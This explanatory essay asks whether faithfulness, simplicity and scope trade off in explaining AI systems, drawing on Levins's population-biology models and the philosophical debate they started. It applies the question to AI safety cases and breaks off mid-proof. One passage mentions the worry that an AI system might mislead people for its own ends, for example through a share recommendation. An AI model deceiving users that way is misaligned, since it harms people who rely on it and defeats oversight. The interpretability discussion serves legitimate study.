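# Faithfulness, simplicity and scope in explaining AI systems: is there a genuine tradeoff?

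## What an explanation of an AI system is asked to do

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system produces the outputs it does. Readers usually want it to be true to the system, be simple enough to understand, and cover much of what the system does. Researchers in several fields have argued that getting more of one of these qualities means accepting less of another. In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins made an early version of this argument about mathematical models of populations. The same argument is now common in research on neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI systems.

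### Why having the weights is not enough

A neural network is a long calculation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes it as layers of connected units called neurons, loosely modelled on brain cells, with a number called a weight for the strength of each connection. The computer first turns the input, such as a sentence, into a list of numbers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes the result on. If a neuron receives 2 and 5 and its weights are 0.5 and −1, the sum is −4. A common choice of function replaces negative sums with zero, so the neuron passes on 0. The next layer does the same with those results, and the last layer's results are the output. Language models add other operations, which are also arithmetic on learned weights. A training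 program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over a vast number of examples so that the network makes fewer mistakes.

Anyone who has the weights can therefore reproduce everything the network does. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) emphasize how odd this makes mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal causes. Observations are exact, experiments repeat perfectly, and a researcher can change any number in mid-calculation and watch what follows. A physicist would have to see and move every particle at will to have the same access. Yet researchers typically cannot tell how a network performs its task, because the method came from training and no person designed it.

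It is always possible to explain a network's output by writing out every multiplication and addition the network performs on the given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation. It contains no error and amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but it is as long as the calculation itself. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they score it against a list of explanatory virtues and find it accurate and precise but not at all simple. It also treats every input separately, so a reader who has worked through one record learns nothing about the next prompt.

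Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that even a record like that can be an explanation. If a conclusion follows from a law and some observations, it still follows when the law is replaced with fifty smaller laws that together imply it. On their view, complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, which depends partly on the reader, but doesn't stop it from being an explanation. They conclude that the supposed tradeoff between the accuracy of AI systems and their "explainability" rests on a confusion about words. They have a point about the words, but the difficulty remains, because a reader who cannot follow the first explanation still needs an easier one. Erasmus and colleagues call producing that easier explanation "interpretation", and they accept that it can reduce accuracy.

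The tradeoff they criticise also concerns a different kind of accuracy. A diagnostic system is accurate if its diagnoses are correct, whereas an explanation of that system is faithful if it describes the system correctly, including its misdiagnoses.

### Faithfulness, simplicity, precision and scope

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the system. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the network's, and explanatorily faithful if the steps that produce them match as well. To make this stricter standard exact, Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the explanation as an algorithm that produces intermediate values *s*ᵢ for each layer *i*. They compare these with the values *x*ᵢ that the network's neurons actually pass on, for inputs from a stated range *D*. The closer the match, the more explanatorily faithful the explanation is over *D*.

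Erasmus and colleagues discuss a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number. One person might explain it as "drop the minus sign if there is one", another as "square the number, then take the square root". Both explanations give the same output for every input, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them. Examining the network's internals might, because the second explanation includes an intermediate step. For an input of −3, that step gives 9, and a researcher can check whether anything in the network tracks the square.

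This matters more because nobody can test a large network on every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a purely behavioural explanation of such a network must therefore either leave out regions of the input or lump different inputs together. Either way, it is a poor guide to inputs unlike those already tried. They worry most about high-stakes uses and about systems that might mislead people for ends of their own. If an AI system recommends buying a share, its past successes give the buyer little protection against being misled, and the buyer would do better to know the reasons for the recommendation. Plausible but conflicting explanations also arise in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and reached apparently valid explanations of the same model, with mechanisms that contradict each other.

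Simplicity is how little a reader must hold in mind to use an explanation. This is hard to measure directly, so researchers use proxies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in the explanation, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, an explanation with a single entity is simple by the first measure, but its description is long if that entity is a ten-page table. None of the measures accounts for who the reader is, although an explanation that is plain to the engineer who built a medical system may be opaque to the radiologist who uses it.

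Precision is how definite an explanation's claims are. "Dropped objects fall" is true. "Dropped objects accelerate towards the Earth at about 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise because it rules out more of what might have happened, but it is also more likely to be wrong. Since an explanation can stay truthful by being vague, precision needs to be assessed separately from truthfulness.

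Scope is the range an explanation covers, and the word has at least three senses that are worth keeping apart.

- **Inputs.** Erasmus and colleagues call one explanation local relative to another if the things it explains are a subset of the things the other explains. For the absolute-value network, "the output equals the input" is a complete account of the positive numbers and of nothing else.
- **Aspects of behaviour.** An account of why a chatbot refuses a request may leave its choice of words untouched. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, makes the general point with a question about Adam: why *Adam* ate the apple and why Adam ate the *apple* call for different answers.
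- **Models.** An explanation may hold for one network or for many. Räz argues that comparisons between models deserve attention alongside comparisons between inputs, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate building blocks that recur in different models from those that one model reuses for different tasks.

An explanation can be broad in one of these senses and narrow in another. For example, a full account of how one network adds numbers covers every sum but may be useless for explaining another network.

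### An invented network with 1,000 kinds of prompt

In an invented example, a network answers 1,000 kinds of prompt. Rule A decides its answer on 900 of them and would give the wrong answer on the other 100. Rule B decides its answer on 90 of those, and the last 10 are exceptions, each with its own cause. Four people explain the network.

| Explanation | Clauses | Kinds of prompt covered | Correct on | Quality given up |
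|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A everywhere" | 1 | 1,000 | 900 | Faithfulness |
| "A on its 900" | 1 | 900 | 900 | Scope (inputs) |
| "A, B and ten exceptions" | 12 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Simplicity |
| "Mostly A" | 1 | 1,000 | True overall, with no claim about any single kind | Precision |

How badly "A everywhere" fails depends on how accuracy is measured. It gives the correct answer in 90% of cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead define accuracy as the probability that the observed data would have if the explanation were true. Let the data be a record of which kinds of prompt follow rule A. Under "A everywhere" the 100 departures are impossible, so the probability is zero and the explanation is refuted. If "Mostly A" means a 0.9 chance of rule A on each kind, the probability is 0.9⁹⁰⁰ × 0.1¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻¹⁴¹. For the twelve-clause explanation it is 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse the maxim that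 nobody interprets a network as such, only at some level of precision and by some measure of that precision.

Counting clauses also makes "A on its 900" look simpler than it is, because the reader has to know which 900 it covers. If they are exactly the prompts in English, a few words can specify them. If they have nothing visible in common, the reader needs a list of the 100 kinds to leave out, and the explanation is no longer short.

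Even so, none of the four is better than another on every quality. They lie on a frontier, where one quality can improve only if another gets worse. Many explanations fall short of this frontier. Suppose a fifth person finds rule A and the ten exceptions but misses rule B. That account has 11 clauses and covers 910 kinds of prompt. Rules A and B together have only 2 clauses and cover 990, so the fifth person could have given a simpler account with more scope and been just as faithful. Extending the scope further takes many more clauses. Adding rule B covered 90 more kinds of prompt with one clause, while covering the last 10 kinds takes 10 more clauses.

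The frontier depends on which explanations are available. If somebody discovered a one-clause rule C that yielded all 1,000 answers, it would replace the twelve-clause rule and make the old frontier obsolete. Something similar happened in astronomy when orbits around the sun replaced epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy's followers had used to describe the planets' motion. A conflict among the explanations people have found so far is therefore weak evidence of a conflict among all possible ones.

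### What the author of a safety case needs

The choice among the four explanations has practical consequences when someone has to approve the network. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other safety-critical industries adopted them later, and the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

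Explanations can be used in such an argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists causal and explanatory arguments among the types an author can use, and mechanistic evidence alongside test results. It also notes that traditional safety cases relied on stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas the behaviour of a modern AI system varies with the prompt. Feakins and colleagues object to AI safety cases that amount to a developer's failure to find problems before release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. They ask for evidence from the system's whole life. An account of its mechanism could supply only some of that, but it could give a reason to expect safe behaviour on prompts that no tester has tried.

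Feakins and colleagues quote the British Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given operating environment. Its premises must be faithful for the argument to be valid, and simple for it to be comprehensible. The application and environment determine its scope.

Suppose that one of the invented network's ten exceptions is a kind of prompt that makes it give instructions for making a poison. An author who relies on "A everywhere" has a false premise about that kind of prompt and no warning that it is false. "Mostly A" is true, but it supports at best a claim about how often the network goes wrong, and a malicious user can choose a prompt that makes it go wrong. "A on its 900" will support a sound argument if the operator can recognise and block the other 100 kinds, but the argument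 then depends on the filter as much as on the explanation. "A, B and ten exceptions" identifies the dangerous kind of prompt. A reviewer can check its twelve clauses, but if a real network needed twelve million, nobody could check them all and the case would no longer be comprehensible.

What an explanation can leave out depends on who is using it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that guarantees about safety-critical systems may need very precise explanations, while a rougher one may be enough for someone who only wants to monitor or steer a model.

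Anyone writing a safety case therefore needs to know whether the tradeoff is genuine, meaning that it limits every possible explanation, or reflects only the explanations people have found so far. They also need to know whether the case can rest on a patchwork, a set of narrow explanations each true of part of the system, if no single explanation will serve. For the invented network, "A on its 900" and "B on its 90" would make a patchwork of two faithful explanations, and neither would cover the poison recipe.

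## 1966 to 1993: Levins's claim that no model can have everything, and the first dispute over it

Biologists argued over this question long before large neural networks existed. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, held that no manageable model of a population can maximize generality, realism and precision at once. Realism is how true a model is to its target, which would correspond to faithfulness in an explanation. Generality is a kind of scope: how many populations or species the model applies to. Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end?*, counts more than 2,800 citations of the essay by October 2024 and notes that surprisingly much of the attention came from philosophers.

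### The one-to-one model

In the mid-1960s two groups of biologists studied populations mathematically, and each left out what the other studied. Population geneticists followed the frequencies of genes in a single population, usually in a constant environment. Population ecologists followed the numbers and ages of several species in a changing environment, but treated all members of a species as genetically alike, so nothing in their models could evolve. This division made sense if evolution was far slower than changes in population size and age. Levins saw growing evidence that both happened at comparable speeds, and he wanted a population biology that dealt with them together.

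The "naive, brute force approach", as he called it, would be a model that mirrors all of this complexity one to one. He estimated that it would need perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations with time lags. A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes, and a time lag makes today's rate depend on past conditions. Biologists would have to measure hundreds of parameters, solve the equations and compare the predictions with nature. Levins had three objections:

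- There are too many parameters to measure. Some have only vague definitions, and many would each take a lifetime.
- Nobody can solve the equations on paper, and they exceed the capacity of even good computers.
- If someone did solve them, the result would be a mass of quotients of sums of products of parameters, with "no meaning for us".

Only the last of these objections applies to a neural network, because a person with the weights can run the whole calculation but cannot follow a complete record of it.

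Models therefore have to be simpler than their targets, and Levins thought that the acceptable simplifications depend on the question. Haldane, Fisher and Wright, the pioneers of mathematical population genetics, all assumed a constant environment, though each knew that real environments vary. They were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect lies between those of the two constant strengths, so including the variation would have complicated the model without helping to answer their question. By 1966 biologists were asking how species adapt to varied environments, and for that question they could no longer assume a constant one.

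### Three strategies

Levins wrote that it would be desirable to have manageable models that maximise generality, realism and precision, but that "this cannot be done". He described three strategies his colleagues used, each of which sacrifices one quality for the other two.

Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They kept only the parameters relevant to the short-term behaviour of the organism they were studying, measured these fairly accurately and solved the equations on a computer. This gave them precise, testable predictions about a particular situation.

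Most physicists who moved into population biology gave up realism. They wrote down very general equations that yield precise results, such as Volterra's equations for predators and prey. If H is the number of prey and P the number of predators, the simplest version is:

dH/dt = rH − cHP

dP/dt = bcHP − mP

Here the prey multiply at rate r, c measures how readily predators catch them, b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and m is the predators' death rate. The equations contain no time lags, no physiological states such as hunger, and no crowding among the prey. The physicists knew this and compared their assumptions to frictionless surfaces and perfect gases. They hoped that many of the errors would cancel and that small departures from realism would cause only small errors in the conclusions. They expected any mismatch between the theory and nature to suggest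 which complication to add next.

Levins and his collaborator Robert MacArthur preferred to give up precision. They often worked with graphs, and assumed only that a curve rises or falls, or bends a certain way, without choosing an equation for it. Such a model might therefore predict the direction in which tropical species differ from temperate ones, but not the size of the difference.

### Robust and fragile results

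Even a flexible model contains artificial assumptions, and a result may depend on those rather than on the biology. Levins compared the problem to reading a map. Everyone knows that places next to each other on the map are next to each other on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper. With a mathematical model, it is much harder to tell which features represent the biology and which are artificial.

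Levins's remedy was to treat the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and when the models led to similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem.

His main example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches. A niche is the range of conditions and resources a species can use. A species can broaden its niche through individuals that each tolerate a wide range, or through polymorphism, in which several inherited forms coexist in one population. Levins used three models to support the claim.

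The fitness-set model compares how well each type of organism does in two environments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wet-weather specialist leaves 2 offspring in wet conditions and 0.2 in dry ones. A dry-weather specialist does the reverse, and a generalist leaves 0.9 in either. Over ten generations, six of them wet and four dry, the numbers multiply:

- Wet-weather specialists shrink to 2⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 0.10 of their starting number.
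- Generalists shrink to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.
- A population that stays half wet-weather and half dry-weather specialists averages 1.1 offspring in every generation, and grows to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times its starting size.

Uncertainty over time therefore favours polymorphism. If wet and dry patches instead lie side by side and every animal spends 60% of its time in the wet ones, the average matters rather than the product. Wet-weather specialists average 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.28, more than the mixed population's 1.1, so the species does best by specialising. If the two environments are similar enough for one type to tolerate both, a single intermediate type does best whether conditions vary over time or between patches.

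In another model, the species has a fixed total of fitness to divide among a continuous range of environments, and fitness given to one does not help in any other. If the environment varies in space on a fine scale, the optimum is to put all the fitness into the most common environment. If it varies over time, the optimum is to divide the total in proportion to how often each environment occurs, because fitness multiplies across generations and a single generation with zero fitness makes the whole product zero. The niche gets broader as the environment becomes more uncertain.

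Neither of these models includes inheritance, so the best population might be one that genes cannot produce. Levins therefore added a model with a single gene in two variants, where the rules of inheritance limit which populations are possible. In this model too, selection can favour a mixed and unspecialised population when each individual lives in one environment or the other, provided neither environment is too rare. The three models differ in whether environments come in separate kinds, whether adapting to one helps in another, and whether genes matter. Levins called the theorem robust because all three give the same result about uncertainty and niche breadth.

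He contrasted this with the proposition that a population with a high intrinsic rate of increase will be smaller on average. Levins reported, without giving the derivation, that it follows from the logistic equation, the standard model of growth towards a limit:

dN/dt = rN(K − N)/K

N is the size of the population, r its intrinsic rate of increase, and K the carrying capacity, which is the level at which growth stops. Another biologist, Egbert Leigh, had derived the same proposition from a system of many predators and prey with no K in it. Levins traced both derivations to the same feature of the mathematics, so the agreement between the two models did not show that the result was robust. In both, a high r speeds up the crash of an overcrowded population as well as the growth of a sparse one. Nobody had intended that when defining r, and whether it is true depends on how the organisms use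 their resources.

The result also reverses if predators remove a fixed share p of the population, which adds the term −pN to the equation. Setting the growth rate to zero then gives N = K(1 − p/r). With K at 1,000 and p at 0.1, a population with r = 0.2 settles at 500 and one with r = 0.5 settles at 800, so the population with the higher rate of increase is now larger. Levins called the theorem interesting but fragile, and said biologists could not assert it as a fact.

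### Sufficient parameters and clusters of models

Biologists can leave out most of the variables in the one-to-one model because many of them matter only through their combined effect. The physiological interactions of an organism's genes, for example, enter population genetics only as part of "fitness". Levins called such a quantity a sufficient parameter, by analogy with a sufficient statistic. The number of heads in 100 tosses is a sufficient statistic for a coin's bias, because the order of the tosses adds no information about it. Levins required only that a few sufficient parameters contain most of the important information about events at their own level.

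Some of these quantities are partly a matter of choice. Levins wanted a measure of niche breadth that equals N for a species that uses N resources equally, and he found two formulas that worked. If pᵢ is the share of a species found on resource i, one formula defines breadth B by log B = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and the other by 1/B = Σ pᵢ². For a species that splits 90 to 10 between two resources, they give about 1.38 and 1.22. They can also rank species differently. In Levins's data on the seasonal niches of Puerto Rican fruit flies, *Drosophila tristriata* has a broader niche than *D. nebulosa* by the logarithmic formula (6.9 against 6.5) and a narrower one by the other (5.7 against 6.2). He considered neither formula the true one and recommended reporting both.

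A sufficient parameter also loses information. Changing weather, patchy habitat and low productivity can all make an environment uncertain, and all have similar effects on niche breadth. A biologist who knows only that the environment is uncertain cannot tell which of these is the cause. Levins listed this loss as one of three sources of imprecision in general models. The other two are vagueness about the exact form of the mathematical functions and the omission of factors that have small effects, or that have large effects only in rare cases. The poison recipe in the invented network would be a factor with large but rare effects.

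For these reasons Levins thought that a satisfactory theory is usually a cluster of models, related in three ways:

- **Alternatives** treat the same phenomenon with different simplifications. The three niche models are an example, and models related in this way can produce robust theorems.
- **Complements** deal with different aspects of the same problem.
- **Nested models** sit at different levels, and the lower one explains what the higher one takes as given. A model of how weather and patchiness produce uncertainty would supply the detail that a model of niche breadth leaves out.

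### Orzack and Sober's definitions

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober published *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* in 1993. They objected that Levins had not defined generality, realism or precision, and had given no argument that the three conflict. Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, quotes the definitions they supplied:

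- One model is more general than another if it applies to more real-world systems.
- One model is more realistic than another if it takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect.
- A model is precise if it generates point predictions, meaning single values and not ranges or directions, for its outputs.

Levins (1993) replied in the same issue of the journal with *A Response to Orzack and Sober*. He rejected their definition of realism as far too narrow, because adding independent variables is only one way to make a model more realistic. He described four kinds of change that often increase realism and differ in their effects on the other two qualities.

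| Change to the model | Example | Generality | Realism | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add variables that affect one another | The predators or food of the species under study | Unclear | Up | Unclear |
| Add a link between existing variables | Plants whose abundance attracts the predators of plant-eaters | Down | Up | Unclear |
| Relax a simplifying assumption | Allow forms of growth other than the logistic | Up | Up | Down |
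| Narrow the range of application | Use dN/dt = rN only for bacteria in their exponential phase | Down | Up | Up |

Adding a variable can reduce realism. A model in which plant growth depends on "nutrients" is vague but true. If a biologist replaces that variable with zinc and magnesium, the model has more variables, but omitting nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium now implies that they matter less. Levins also objected to treating precision as all or nothing. An equation with symbols for its coefficients is more precise than a diagram of flows and less precise than the same equation with numbers in it.

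Orzack and Sober were right to ask for definitions, since nobody can test a claim about undefined qualities. Levins was right that counting variables is a poor measure of realism, but he offered no other measure. He argued that a model's realism depends on the problem under study, so nobody can rank models by realism without specifying a problem. If so, anyone who claims that realism conflicts with generality must first say which problem the models are for.

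### The extra term in the growth equation

Orzack and Sober's main argument against the tradeoff compares two equations for the growth of a population:

dN/dt = rN

dN/dt = rN + aN²

In the shorter equation, the population grows at the same rate per head however crowded it is. The term aN² allows crowding to change that rate, and a is negative if crowding slows growth. Because a can also be zero, the longer equation covers every population the shorter one does, as well as others, so it is more general by Orzack and Sober's definition. It is also more realistic, because it takes account of another variable that is known to matter. It is no less precise, because once a biologist has put in numbers for r and a, it gives point predictions just as the shorter one does. Orzack and Sober concluded that the conflict is not inevitable, since a modeller can gain generality and realism without losing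 precision.

Levins replied that he had claimed nobody can maximise all three qualities together. He had never said that they cannot increase together, a claim he thought absurd, because anyone could make a model worse in all three respects and then undo the damage.

He illustrated the difference with a diagram whose axes measure two qualities, such as generality and realism. The models available at a given time fill a region of the diagram. A poor model lies near the origin, and almost any change improves it in both respects. Closer to the region's outer boundary, fewer changes improve both qualities, and they bring only small gains, though a modeller can still gain a lot of one quality by giving up some of the other. On the boundary, the frontier described earlier for the invented network, more of one quality always means less of the other. By this account, Orzack and Sober had found a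 model still inside the region and moved it outwards.

Levins's claim would fail for one shape of region, a rectangle, because the model in its far corner would have both the greatest generality and the greatest realism available. Levins considered this a special case and put the burden of proof on anyone who believes that the models of population biology form such a region.

Levins has the stronger case about what the 1966 essay claimed, because the disputed sentence is about models that "maximize" the three qualities. But the essay invited the other reading by also calling the three "contradictory" and the conflicts "irreconcilable". His position on the burden of proof is weaker. He is right that a rectangle is a special shape, and that it would be a coincidence if the most general model were also the most realistic. But his diagram only illustrates what a tradeoff would be and doesn't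 show that one exists, because he drew the curved boundary without deriving it from anything. He also admitted that in 1966 the claim had seemed too obvious to need an argument.

Levins also argued that the extra term adds work. To a mathematician zero is a number like any other, but a biologist who adds a factor to a model has to look for it, think about it and perhaps run experiments to exclude it. A model that covered every case would fill up with terms for predators that catch nothing and competitors that do not compete. Zero also differs in kind from the values near it. With r at 0.1, the population in the longer equation levels off at 1,000 if a is −0.0001 and at 100,000 if a is −0.000001, but never levels off if a is exactly zero. This is why biologists usually test whether a coefficient differs significantly from zero rather than from some other value, such as −0.017.

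By Orzack and Sober's definitions, the longer equation is more general and more realistic, and nothing Levins says about zero changes that. He is right that the extra term has a drawback, but most of that drawback is the work of measuring and thinking about another factor, and Orzack and Sober's definitions of generality, realism and precision don't include work.

### Whether the choice of strategy is a matter of taste

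Orzack and Sober also worried that Levins's view would make choosing between models a matter of taste, because each kind would be judged only by its own standards. They wanted scientists to compare models by their assumptions and their fit to the data.

Plutynski agrees that this would be a good reason to reject Levins's view, but doubts that the view implies it. On her reading, the tradeoff is practical and arises when scientists ask different questions about a complicated system, and models built for different questions can still contribute to a single test. Her example is a result that Motoo Kimura derived in 1968 about neutral mutations, which neither help nor harm the organism. Suppose a population has N members with two copies of each gene, and mutations arise at rate u per copy. Then 2Nu new mutations appear in each generation. Each has a chance of 1/(2N) of eventually spreading to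 the whole population, so the rate at which mutations take over is 2Nu × 1/(2N) = u, whatever the size of the population.

This result is general and precise but not realistic, because it assumes that mutations are perfectly neutral and independent of one another. It still works as a baseline. In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman examined the gene for an enzyme, alcohol dehydrogenase, in three species of fruit fly. They counted the mutations that change the protein and the silent ones that do not. If all the mutations were neutral, the ratio of the two kinds should be the same between species as within them. They found more protein-changing differences between the species than this predicts, and inferred that natural selection had favoured some of them. Adding parameters to make Kimura's model realistic would have made it unsuitable as a baseline.

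Sober replied to Plutynski that such uses belong to the discovery of hypotheses, whereas his and Orzack's criticism was about how scientists justify them. The fruit-fly study is evidence against his reply, because the unrealistic model was part of the test. It also resolves the worry about taste, since researchers used data to decide the matter in the end.

### Whether agreement among false models proves anything

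Orzack and Sober also criticized Levins's idea of a robust theorem, a result that several models all imply. They distinguished three situations, which Weisberg (2005) sets out in *Robustness Analysis*: a scientist may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all of them are false, or not know either way. The result has to be true only if at least one model is true. But scientists look for robust results because all their models contain simplifications and are, strictly speaking, false. Orzack and Sober concluded that Levins was proposing a way to confirm a statement without observing anything.

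Levins replied that they had left out the structure of the models. Each one combines a common core C, which the biologist trusts or wants to test, with a varying part V that is there for convenience or holds only in some cases. If C with V₁ implies R, and C with V₂ implies R, and so on, then:

C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ or …) implies R

If the Vs cover every admissible alternative, one of them must hold, so C alone implies R. Levins thought that if they cover only some, confidence in the step from C to R should grow with the range they cover. Biologists rely on observation to choose the core and the plausible Vs, and again to test the predictions.

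Weisberg shows how this works with Volterra's predators and prey. In the equations given earlier, the populations rise and fall around averages of r/c predators and m/(bc) prey. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r, the growth rate of the prey, and raises m, the death rate of the predators, so the average number of predators falls and the average number of prey rises. With invented values of r = 1, m = 0.5, c = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the averages are 100 predators and 500 prey. If the pesticide changes r to 0.8 and m to 0.7, they become 80 predators and 700 prey. Weisberg then adds a carrying capacity for the prey. If it is 2,000, the same pesticide reduces the predators from 75 to 52 and again raises the prey from 500 to 700. The pesticide also has this effect when the model limits how much each predator can eat. But the endless regular cycles of the original model disappear as soon as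 the prey have a carrying capacity.

In this example, C is the condition that the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators, and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. The Vs are the different assumptions about crowding and appetite. R is the result that the pesticide helps the prey, which is bad for a farmer if the prey are the pest.

Orzack and Sober's objection is correct as a claim about any set of false models, and Weisberg accepts it. Levins's own fragile theorem supports it, since two models agreed there only because they shared an unintended feature. Levins's formula does not really contradict the objection either. If C is true and one of the Vs must hold, then at least one of the complete models is true, and Orzack and Sober agreed that R follows in that case. The formula adds that nobody needs to know which model is true.

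They still disagree about the usual case, in which every V is an idealisation and the list is incomplete. Then the formula proves nothing about R, and the biologist has to judge whether the models are varied enough. Weisberg concludes that comparing models yields conditional statements of the form "other things being equal, if C then R". Confidence that these statements apply to nature comes from the past success of that kind of mathematics in describing such systems. To apply one to a particular lake or field, a biologist also needs evidence that C holds there and that nothing else interferes. This limits how much support a safety argument could get from agreement among several simplified explanations.

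### Manageability and understandability

Levins asked why anyone would stop adding terms to a model if doing so always improved its generality, realism and precision. Part of his answer was that a larger model can be less precise. Some of the added variables are hard to measure, and in many models extra complexity makes the outcome more sensitive to small errors and, in the extreme case, chaotic. He observed that very large models of ecosystems, epidemics and the world economy had not predicted noticeably better than simpler ones.

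The rest of the answer is that people have to use the model. Levins's three objections to the one-to-one model concerned what biologists could measure, solve or understand. He did not object that such a model would be false or that it would apply to too few populations. In his reply, he recalled that the 1966 essay had mentioned manageability and understandability as further criteria but had "not pursued" them, and he listed both among the dimensions along which models differ. Together they amount to what this discussion calls simplicity.

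Hasnes-Beninson argues that intelligibility is the one requirement in Levins's essay that a modeller cannot sacrifice, and that it makes the other tradeoffs necessary. On this reading, Levins argued only that a model that maximised generality, realism and precision together would be unmanageable, not that the three are opposed to one another. The philosopher James Justus connects the two neglected criteria, pointing out that complicated models that are hard to manage are also hard to comprehend, and therefore often hinder understanding.

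Better computers relieve only part of this difficulty. Levins had no access to a computer when he wrote the essay, and Hasnes-Beninson finds that he did not use them in his work until the mid-1970s, although a close collaborator was a pioneer of computer simulation. He explained why in a draft now in his archive: computers make it fairly easy to solve even highly complex problems numerically, but the solution does not usually show why the system behaves as it does. If that is the main obstacle, the conflict Levins found in 1966 is between simplicity and the other three qualities taken together. Neither side in 1993 settled the separate question of whether faithfulness and scope would still conflict for a reader with unlimited patience.

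## 2003 to 2025: which tradeoffs in modelling can be proved

When Orzack and Sober added a term to the growth equation in 1993, they were testing a claim about the logic of models. Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, denied that Levins had made such a claim. He reads Levins as saying that population biologists must trade one quality for another because living systems are complex and modellers are severely limited in what they can measure, solve and understand. Levins himself had said in the 1993 exchange that the subject was model building, not models.

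This reading removes the extra term, since Orzack and Sober's comparison left out the modeller's work. But it also weakens the claim. If the conflict comes from the limits of modellers, it changes whenever they do, and a faster computer or a better instrument may end it. Saying that something cannot be done then means that people with certain tools cannot do it, and the evidence has to come from studying people and tools.

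Weisberg offered another defence in 2006. He read the essay as fundamentally a justification for using several idealised models instead of the brute-force approach's single complete model. He saw that this leaves a difficulty, because modellers who accept from the start that their models are inaccurate need some way to know when one is accurate enough. They also need a reason to prefer several inaccurate models to a single good one, and the tradeoff was supposed to provide that reason.

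In *What, If Anything, Is "The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology?"*, Orzack (2005) replied to Odenbaugh that Levins's claim is logically incoherent, sorts models into arbitrary classes and gives modellers no useful guidance. Appealing to human limits does not answer the charge of incoherence. Anyone who claims that two qualities exclude each other must still define both and prove that they do.

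### Four relationships that people call tradeoffs

In *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, Matthewson and Weisberg (2009) defined precision and generality and proved a tradeoff between them, but did not do the same for realism. They first distinguished relationships that earlier writers had treated as the same.

- **Simple attenuation:** more of one quality makes the other harder to achieve. Both can still rise if the modeller puts in the work.
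- **Strict tradeoff:** more of one quality always means less of the other, and the reverse.
- **Increase tradeoff:** the two qualities can never both increase, though one may rise while the other stays the same.
- **Levins tradeoff:** the two qualities cannot both be at their maximum in one model.

Simple attenuation is about effort, whereas no amount of effort gets around the other three.

A strict tradeoff is the strongest of these. It implies an increase tradeoff, because two qualities that always move in opposite directions never rise together. It also implies a Levins tradeoff as long as the models differ at all. If one model had the most of both qualities, any model with less of one would need more than the maximum of the other, which is impossible.

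An increase tradeoff does not imply a Levins tradeoff. Suppose only three models exist, and they score (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2) on two qualities. No move from one model to another raises both scores, yet the (2, 2) model has the maximum of each. A Levins tradeoff does not imply an increase tradeoff either. If the models instead score (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), moving from (1, 1) to either of the others raises both scores, but no model scores 3 on both.

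Levins's 1993 diagram shows the last situation. In these terms, Orzack and Sober's longer equation is a counterexample to an increase tradeoff between generality and realism, but not to a Levins tradeoff.

### Precision, and what generality belongs to

Orzack and Sober had called a model precise if its outputs are single values. Matthewson and Weisberg use the word for how finely a description of a model specifies its parameters. Suppose a biologist writes that a population's growth rate is 1.5 ± 0.1. The uncertainty is 0.1, and the rate may lie anywhere between 1.4 and 1.6. Precision is one divided by the width of that range:

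precision = 1 / (2 × uncertainty)

A growth rate of 1.5 ± 0.1 therefore has a precision of 5, and 1.50 ± 0.01 has a precision of 50.

A description with a range in it fits many models at once. One model has a growth rate of exactly 1.43, another of exactly 1.5, and "1.5 ± 0.1" fits them both. Generality can therefore mean the number of targets to which a single model applies, or the number to which at least one model in the set applies. (A target is whatever the modeller wants to represent, such as a population of beetles. A model applies to it if the two match closely enough by the modeller's own standard.)

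The targets can also be actual or merely possible. Actual generality counts only populations that exist, while possible generality also includes those that could exist but do not. Theorists often care about these merely possible populations. For example, a biologist who asks why no species has three sexes has to model species with three sexes.

### The proof

We can start with the set of models that fit a growth rate of "1.5 ± 0.1" and tighten the description to "1.50 ± 0.01". For simplicity, a model here applies to a population only if it matches that population's growth rate exactly.

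1. Every model that fits the tighter description also fits the looser one, so tightening adds no models to the set.
2. Tightening removes some models, such as the one with a growth rate of 1.59.
3. A population that grows at a rate of 1.59 is possible, whether or not one exists.
4. None of the remaining models matches that population, so the set now applies to fewer possible populations than before.
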